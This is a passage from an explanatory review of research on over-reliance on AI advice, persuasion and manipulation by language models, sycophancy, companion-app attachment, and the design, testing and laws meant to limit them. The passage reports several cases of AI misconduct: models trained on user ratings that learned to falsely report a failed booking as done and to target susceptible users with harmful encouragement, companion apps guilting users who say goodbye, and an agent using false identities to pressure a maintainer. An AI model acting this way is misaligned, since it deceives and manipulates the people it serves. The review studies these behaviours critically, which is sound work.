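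Neither a friendly, human-like tone nor a label saying whether a human or an AI wrote the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People did rate advice more highly when it was labeled as human. The adviser's approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. In this case, a reputation for machine-like neutrality may cause more over-trust than a human-like manner does.

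The study had no neutral reply, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The percentages therefore measure the gap between approval and disapproval, and some of that gap may come from people who felt less sure of themselves after criticism. For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think the critical reply was the better one. For the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, and the critical chatbot had to disapprove regardless of what the user had done, so some of its users may have become willing to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The experiment clearly shows that the chatbot's opinion influenced people, but it doesn't show that the flattered group ended up with the less accurate view. Cheng and colleagues also didn't follow participants to see whether they made up with the other person.

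### Accepting wrong answers

Over-reliance on a system is easier to detect when questions have correct answers. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer, but those with access to AI advice almost never did, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the result had no consequences for them, they answered more questions than people without AI but gave fewer correct answers. Some must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

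Paying people for accuracy partly restored their willingness to say they didn't know. They could evidently use their own judgement but often hadn't bothered. The researchers suggest that having a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same wrong answer in fluent and clumsy wording. The experiments also gave people much worse advice than a current assistant usually does, so participants may have carried over trust they had formed when the advice was better.

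Professionals make similar mistakes. In a 2023 study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues included a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI. In another 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were categories on a screen, with no voice or personality. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

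Court records provide evidence of over-reliance on AI in ordinary work. By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred cases in which someone had relied on material invented by AI, often citations to judgments that don't exist. The lawyers involved could have looked the citations up, so these are clear examples of over-reliance. The cases don't show how common over-reliance is, because nobody counts the lawyers who found the false citation before filing.

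### Ignoring good advice

In other experiments, people trusted a system too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, often their own. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

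This seems to contradict the evacuation study, in which people followed a robot that had just got lost. But Dietvorst's participants had time to think, an obvious alternative, and a record of the model's errors at the task they were about to give it. People in the evacuation study had to decide immediately, and they may not have seen the robot's wrong turn on the way to a survey as evidence of how it would behave in a fire. When the robot made its errors during the emergency, some of them stopped following it.

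Doctors have also failed to benefit from a capable assistant. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. It may have done better alone than with doctors partly because the researchers wrote a careful prompt for its solo attempt, while the doctors had to write their own. A trial that records only the final diagnosis can't distinguish doctors who rejected good advice from doctors who never got it out of the system.

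## How human-like systems persuade, manipulate and create attachment

Campaigns, charities, advertisers and the makers of companion apps gain when people change their minds, donate or keep talking, whereas the AI in the diagnosis trial gained nothing when a doctor followed its advice. A language model lets these groups hold a separate conversation with each person and adjust it to that person's replies.

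### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Researchers usually use "persuasion" broadly, to mean any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) divides persuasion by how the influence works. Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts and sound reasons and lets her weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens her ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, so the rescue robot's white lie about the jammed door would count, even though it served the team.

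Suppose the company behind the calendar assistant wants its user to pay for a premium plan. The assistant could use rational persuasion by telling her, truthfully, that the plan would have warned her about Thursday's clash. It could deceive her by saying that the offer ends tonight when it doesn't. It could also wait until 5:45 on Thursday, when she is late to collect her child, and mention that premium users get urgent alerts.

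People could reasonably disagree about whether the 5:45 message is manipulative. It is true, and a parent's fear of being late is a good reason to want better alerts. But the timing helps the company because the parent is too rushed to think about the price. Akbulut and colleagues count appeals to fear as a sign of manipulation, but a doctor who frightens a smoker with accurate lung cancer figures gives him a reason to stop.

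Their definition also requires the influence to be deliberate, which is hard to apply to a language model. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids the problem by defining manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator cares whether the influence works but not whether it shows people good reasons. A system trained only to change minds fits that description, whether or not it has intentions.

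What counts as harm is also disputed. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues hold that trying to bypass someone's reasoning harms that person even if the attempt fails. Most experiments can't settle such questions because they measure how much people's opinions changed, and a trick can change an opinion as much as a good argument can.

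### Tailoring the argument to the person

A persuader can tailor arguments to what they know about a listener. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can do this. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

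The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal information. It shows the change in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −16% | −42% to +23% |
| GPT-4 without personal information | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81% | +26% to +161% |

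Only the last result was statistically significant. An increase of 81.2% means odds of 1.812 to 1, or a probability of $1.812/2.812$, which is 64.4%. The widely quoted claim that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64% of the time comes from this calculation. The figure excludes debates where the two were equally persuasive.

The trial doesn't establish that the personal information made the difference. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it, but that was a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) put the increase in odds at 49%, with a range from −3% to +128%, so tailoring may have helped a great deal or not at all.

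Other studies disagree about whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Sandra Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT tailor advertisements, political appeals and health messages to readers' personalities or moral values. The tailored messages influenced readers' attitudes and what they said they intended to do.

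The largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and afterwards. In some conversations the model had the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some models were also trained on details such as age and party. Personal information added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounted for less than a twentieth of the change.

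This fits the finding that demographic details hardly help a system predict what a particular person will do. If a system can't tell from someone's age and political party how she will answer a question, it probably can't tell which argument will convince her either.

But every conversation is partly tailored, because the model responds to what the person writes. Hackenburg and colleagues measured only what extra information added. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, though they also let the model say more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 addressed the particular conspiracy theory each participant believed. Belief fell by about 21%, and the effect lasted at least two months. The survey suggests asking which kind of tailoring works best, since a system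 with personal information can always ignore it.

### Packing a conversation with claims

The same British experiments compared several other ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Give the model personal information | 0.4 |
| Use a model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Tell it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Pick the most promising of several drafts (open models) | 2.3 |
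| Use a newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the other person. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method raised the effect of commercial models by only 0.6 points on average.

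Hackenburg and colleagues also tried eight written strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: presenting the policy in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser draws out people's experiences and listens without judgement.

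The most persuasive strategies also produced the most checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The instruction to use facts therefore led to at least nine inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two otherwise.

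The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more convincing. The falsehoods more likely arise because a model pressed for more facts runs short of true ones that support its case.

### Language models against expert persuaders

A person can't produce 25 claims in a few minutes of typing, so this mechanism should give language models an advantage over even skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested that prediction in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint released in June 2026 and since revised. Their human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were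 paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made 54% more checkable claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people performed reliably better than the AI.

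The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. This is good evidence that volume and speed produced the advantage, but weaker evidence that the number of claims did, because shorter, slower replies also have less room for examples, explanation and courtesy. Participants also rated the restricted AI as less understanding and less enjoyable, although their ratings of its arguments fell most.

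In a further experiment with real money, the AI and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The firm had collected for this charity for seven years, but its canvassers normally rely on seeing and hearing the person. Here they worked by text, so the AI's advantage may not apply to a conversation on a doorstep.

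Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation may still matter shortly before a vote or a purchase, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

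These results make the definition of rational persuasion harder to apply. The AI mostly offered facts and reasons, as a rational persuader should. But 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. If people had weighed the evidence, the true claims should have been more persuasive. A persuader could therefore say only true things and still persuade people because they can't check its claims fast enough.

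### Fear, guilt and suspicion

Akbulut and colleagues studied emotional and social pressure more directly, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

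When the model was told to use manipulative techniques, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained at least one. Without those instructions, 8.8% did, so the goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation. Another language model counted these replies, after the researchers had compared its judgements with people's.

More manipulation usually didn't lead to more influence. Both versions of the model changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. In the investment task, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening a view people already held, but no better at reversing one or at getting them to stake their bonus. The model did worst in the supplement task, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's preferences, perhaps because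 the cards in that task looked like customer reviews.

Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings were correlated with more change in their beliefs. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. A model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

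The experiments avoided serious harm for ethical reasons, and the participants talked to a stranger about made-up funds and pills. AI systems can also pressure people who never agreed to take part in a test. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer.

### Learning to manipulate from users' approval

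A language model can learn to manipulate people without anyone asking for it if the developer's training method rewards manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect for free. Other language models played the users. In each round, the model being trained held thousands of conversations, then learned to produce more replies like those the users had liked most and fewer like those they had liked least.

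In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. They gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to give it. The models started with safety training and behaved almost entirely well at first, but the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

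The researchers then made the simulated population more realistic, so that only 2% of users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to give the 2% harmful encouragement while still giving everyone else sound advice.

Suppose 98% of users prefer sound advice and 2% prefer encouragement, and each user gives 1 point for the reply she prefers and 0 for the other. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the reply it prefers averages 1.00. Training therefore rewards the model for identifying susceptible users and encouraging them instead of giving them sound advice, while the developer sees average satisfaction rise by only 0.02.

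In most of these tests, the susceptible users' profiles implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without these hints. Scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests barely changed, because those tests didn't include the users who brought out the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the assistant switched from lying to talking users out of the trip.

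The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers had written them to do so. The models were also small and dated from 2024. The study shows what training will do if some users reward harmful replies, but it does not measure how many real users do.

Some evidence has since come from real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The update changed the model's behavior in general, and nobody has shown that the model singled out susceptible users.

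The same pattern appears with other rewards. Later in 2025, Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to stick to the facts.

### When the user says goodbye

A companion system is a conversational system offered or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Its maker usually earns more if people keep using it, so it is useful to study how the system responds when someone tries to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues did this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They had GPT play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion app and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps and sorted the manipulative ones by type.

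Karpas (2026) reports in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that five of six apps (PolyBuzz, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai and Replika) used an emotionally manipulative tactic nearly 40% of the time when users said goodbye. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user with questions, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding on to the user. The sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, used none of these tactics.

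De Freitas's team also ran experiments in which people chatted with a companion and received different farewells. The tactics kept people talking longer. The most effective was fear of missing out, such as a hint that the companion had one more thing to tell them, while guilt and coercion worked less well. Karpas, who interviewed De Freitas, suggests that people often recognise and resist heavy-handed pressure, which is consistent with the weak effect of guilt in the DeepMind experiments.

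In the paper's most quoted result, a manipulative farewell increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally send almost nothing after saying goodbye, so a 14-fold increase can be only a few messages. People stayed more out of curiosity or annoyance than enjoyment, and the tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app. The experiments show that a companion can delay someone's departure, but not that it makes anyone dependent.

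They also don't show why the apps behave this way. A company might have written the tactic into the model's instructions, or trained the model to keep people in the app longer. Or a model asked to play a devoted partner may simply be imitating clingy lovers in its training text.

Some users come to feel responsible for the character. In a 2022 study of posts by Replika users, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues found people who believed the companion had its own needs and that they had to meet them. The sociologist Sherry Turkle had noticed the same thing with the Tamagotchi in the 1990s. She said such objects push our "evolutionary buttons", because people respond to anything that seems to need their care.

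### Whether companions relieve loneliness

People also have good reasons to use companion systems. In experiments published in 2025, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. People who used a companion every day for a week reported less loneliness after the sessions than before them. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 of 1,006 student users of Replika volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These reports should be taken seriously, but they can't show what would have happened without the app.

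Yutong Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and found that those who used it mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively and had little support from other people. People with small social networks were more likely to use it for companionship in the first place.

That last finding makes the rest hard to interpret. Suppose a town has 100 lonely people and 100 who aren't lonely. If 40 of the lonely people and 10 of the others become heavy users, 80% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 40% of everyone else, even if the app has no effect on anyone. To find out what the app does, researchers have to randomly assign who uses it.

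The best-known randomised trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

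The first version of the paper reported some advantages for voice, which shrank among heavy users. The revised version found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. In both, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results. This doesn't prove that heavy use makes people lonely, although news reports often presented it as proof. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot, not the amount of use, so lonelier people may have talked for longer. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

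Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either use Replika or play word games every day for three weeks, and found no significant difference between the two groups' social lives or relationships. People who wanted more social contact tended to see the companion as more human-like, and people who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their relationships with others. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

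In a larger set of trials with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) used steering vectors, as in Anthropic's work on emotion concepts, to make a model more or less inclined to seek a relationship with its user. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and created the most attachment. A month of use had no detectable benefit for participants' psychological or social health, though there were signs that they still wanted to use the system.

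These results can all be true. A conversation may ease loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is a month later, much as most of the opinion change in the persuasion experiments had worn off by the autumn. Some people may also benefit while others are harmed, which an average would not show. In OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations, released with the MIT trial, a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. A trial of 1,000 ordinary volunteers may include very few such users.

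### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Researchers use "attachment" in several senses. It can mean fondness, as in everyday speech, but in psychology it usually means a bond in which someone turns to a particular person for comfort, feels safer in that person's presence and is distressed by separation. Addiction differs from both in that it normally involves losing control over a habit and continuing it despite serious harm. Someone who talks to an AI companion every night may be fond of it without being addicted to it or attached to it in the psychological sense.

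A 2026 review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found no proof of true attachment or addiction to companion systems. Many studies rely on questionnaires adapted from research on human relationships or on gambling and social media. People who say they would miss their chatbot score higher on these, but they might also say they would miss a possession such as a car. Such bonds may still exist, but hardly any studies have followed heavy users long enough to find out.

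The strongest sign that users form a real bond with an AI companion is how they reacted when a company changed one. In February 2023 Replika's maker abruptly removed its erotic role play, and many users said their partner had become cold or been replaced by someone else. De Freitas and colleagues found that users' online posts became much more negative, and that many wrote about the change as if mourning a loss. The company made the change for everyone at once, so unhappy people choosing to be affected can't explain the reaction. However, users who post on a forum about their companion are probably more devoted than most, and the episode doesn't show whether the relationship was good or bad for them before the change.

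People can also become dependent on products that aren't sold as companions. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many people who start using general-purpose chatbots for other tasks come to rely on them emotionally within a few days. A team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying how this happens. Because the conversations are private, the team has begun with court documents from cases in which people allege that a chatbot caused serious harm. These documents can show how a relationship developed message by message, but the team had not reported any findings when the article was published.

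## What limits over-trust and manipulation: design, tests and law

Lawsuits usually come after the harm. To prevent over-trust and manipulation, developers can change how a system behaves and test the result, and legislators can require them to do both. Early laws mostly required chatbots to identify themselves as machines.

### Telling people that it is a machine

Disclosure can have a large effect when people would otherwise assume they are dealing with a person. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient staff. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who had been told were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable, although it was the same program. Disclosure prevented a deception,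 but it probably also put some people off an offer that suited them.

Labels do much less to weaken an argument. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that effect, although about 95% of those who saw a label believed it. Readers may have judged the argument on its content, which is reasonable, but then a label offers little protection against a system that makes claims faster than anyone can check them.

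People who use companion systems usually know they are talking to a program, as Weizenbaum's secretary did. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who doubt that mandatory reminders will help these users much. A reminder may add to the distress of someone who turned to the chatbot because of isolation. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, they think reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations, and they call for research on how to deliver them. Because their paper presents an argument without an experiment, it can't show how often reminders cause harm.

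### Toning down the character

A developer can also stop a system from claiming feelings or a personal life. Morris could keep saying he hates the office printer, because nobody takes that seriously, but he would no longer tell a user that he had missed her over the weekend.

The best evidence on whether design can limit attachment comes from month-long trials led by Hannah Rose Kirk. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that relationship-seeking models increased people's distress at separation by 6.0 percentage points, their reliance on the system by 2.7 and their willingness to confide in it by 2.5. They also increased people's sense of being understood by 10.3 points. Toning down this behaviour should reduce attachment, but users would lose some of what they value.

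The change is harder on people who already have a companion. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a user whose companion had stopped sending affectionate messages, flowers and poems as saying "you don't do those things anymore." A company can avoid this loss by setting limits before it releases the product.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made the best-known case for restraint in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He argued that developers could soon build systems that seem conscious, whether or not they are, and that many people would then campaign for the systems' rights and welfare. He wanted companies to avoid signs of consciousness, such as claims to have experiences, and to build in moments that break the illusion. He did not object to giving AI a personality. Two months later, Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an animated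 face called Mico.

Others defend human-like design because it can help people. A voice lets people who can't see a screen or type use a system. A 2013 meta-analysis by Noah Schroeder and colleagues found that on-screen tutor characters improved learning slightly, with an effect size of 0.19. New York State's Office for the Aging gave talking companion robots to older residents and reported a 95% reduction in loneliness, but this is weak evidence because the agency was reporting on its own programme and had no comparison group.

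Much of this help doesn't depend on the claims that worry Suleyman. A tutor can have a face and a patient voice without claiming to suffer when a pupil logs off. Comfort is harder to provide without such claims, because people value replies that seem to come from someone who cares. Removing the claims is unlikely to make users check answers more carefully, since people in the test across several countries didn't trust the human-like chatbot more overall.

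### Expressing doubt where it belongs

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The Oxford Uehiro blog discusses whether this is enough to protect people from their tendency to see a mind in the chatbot. The notice also appears under every answer, so it can't help a user tell which ones are wrong.

Expressions of doubt are more useful when they vary with the system's accuracy. Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of the problem on tests that give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know", so that guessing always pays. They propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains from answering only if

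$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p > t$$

With $t = 0.75$, a mistake loses 3 points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Horvitz's rule for offering help works the same way.

OpenAI published results for two of its models on a test of obscure facts. The last column applies the 3-point penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions |
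|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −56 |

A ranking by accuracy alone would favour o4-mini, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the more cautious model. But the cautious model left half the questions unanswered, so a user who wanted a rough guess might find it less useful.

### Making people stop and think

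Another approach is to make users commit to an answer before they see the system's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this design and two similar ones, which delayed the advice or gave it only on request. The 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Those given these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who immediately saw the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

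Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people reject good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

Under the earlier formula for a person's score out of 100, $94 - 14\,o - 24\,u$, this can cancel the benefit. If committing first reduces over-reliance ($o$) from 50% to 30% but raises under-reliance ($u$) from 25% to 40%, the person's score falls from 81 to 80.2. The design is more useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

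Break reminders target how long people use an agent rather than how well they make decisions. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest a pause during long sessions, but it didn't publish evidence that they reduce dependence. A 2014 study by Michael Auer and colleagues gives some idea of what to expect. When an online slot machine showed a message after 1,000 consecutive games, about 1% of players stopped there, compared with about 0.1% without the message. About 99% therefore kept playing despite the message. A hard time limit would have a larger effect, but it would also cut some people off in the middle of conversations they needed.

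### Training a model to disagree

After withdrawing the update that made GPT-4o flattering, OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy by scoring its replies for sycophancy and using the scores as part of the reward. In OpenAI's own test, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

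Many users disliked the less flattering GPT-5 when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI gave paying customers GPT-4o back, and it then made GPT-5 warmer. A company that reduces flattery can therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, as we would expect from the experiments on agreeable advice.

Models that are rarely sycophantic in new conversations may also fail to correct sycophancy in existing ones. In December 2025, Anthropic described a test in which newer Claude models continued real conversations where earlier ones had been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped being sycophantic 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%, although all three had done much better than their predecessors in the company's ordinary sycophancy tests. Anthropic attributed these results partly to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

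### Counting human-like behaviour

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) presents AnthroBench, which measures how human-like an assistant acts over several turns. It counts 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and attempts to build a relationship, for example by expressing empathy.

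The researchers wrote 30 opening messages for each group, such as a question about what the system liked doing as a child. They adapted each one to eight scenarios involving friendship, life coaching, careers or planning, which gave 960 openings. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user and talked to each system for five turns, producing 4,800 replies per system. Three other language models then judged whether each reply showed each behaviour, and a behaviour counted if at least two of them found it. (Software simply counted the first-person pronouns.)

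Four systems from 2024 showed similar patterns of human-like behaviour. Only first-person pronouns and validation of the user appeared in more than half of each system's replies. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship.

For most behaviours, more than half of first appearances came after the opening reply. This is a good reason to test more than one turn, but it doesn't show that systems become more human-like as they talk. If a behaviour had a constant 10% chance of appearing in each reply, 76% of its first appearances would still come in turns two to five. Human-like replies were also more likely after an earlier one, which is better evidence of a build-up, although an emotional topic could also explain that.

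Ibrahim and colleagues checked the measure with 1,101 people, who talked to either a very human-like version of a system or a much less human-like one. The participants' impressions of how human it seemed agreed with the automated counts. Saying "I" and claiming a childhood each count as one behaviour, so the counts don't measure harm.

### Testing for manipulation and reliance

Developers disagree about how to classify the risk of manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most serious risks, and said it would handle the problem through usage rules and instructions to its models. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its equivalent policy. Its 2026 experiments with more than 10,000 people came from this work.

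To test emotional reliance, developers usually collect difficult conversations, define a good reply and count how often the model gives one. In October 2025, OpenAI published results for conversations in which a user showed unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. According to an automated grader, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. The standard was uncertain, because the clinicians who rated replies for the project agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened attachment in a given week, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

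Tests with simulated users are cheap and repeatable, but they can miss the people most at risk. Crowdworkers rated AnthroBench's simulated user 4.5 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.5 for the systems under test. But a simulator can seem human and still behave like one typical person, so a test may leave out the few users who reward harmful replies. Simulated users also don't show how people's habits change over time, such as whether they return every night for a month or cancel plans with friends. To detect such changes, developers need long trials with real people and records of actual use, which raise problems of privacy and consent.

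### Laws in force on 4 December 2026

Several governments have stopped relying on companies' own tests. The table separates the rules that already apply from those that don't.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| EU bans on harmful manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| New York's first companion law | 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 |
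| China's rules on human-like interaction services | 15 July 2026 |
| EU duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| New York's ban on "unsafe" companion features for minors | 1 January 2027 |
| California's Adam's Law, Georgia's companion law | 1 July 2027 |

### The European Union

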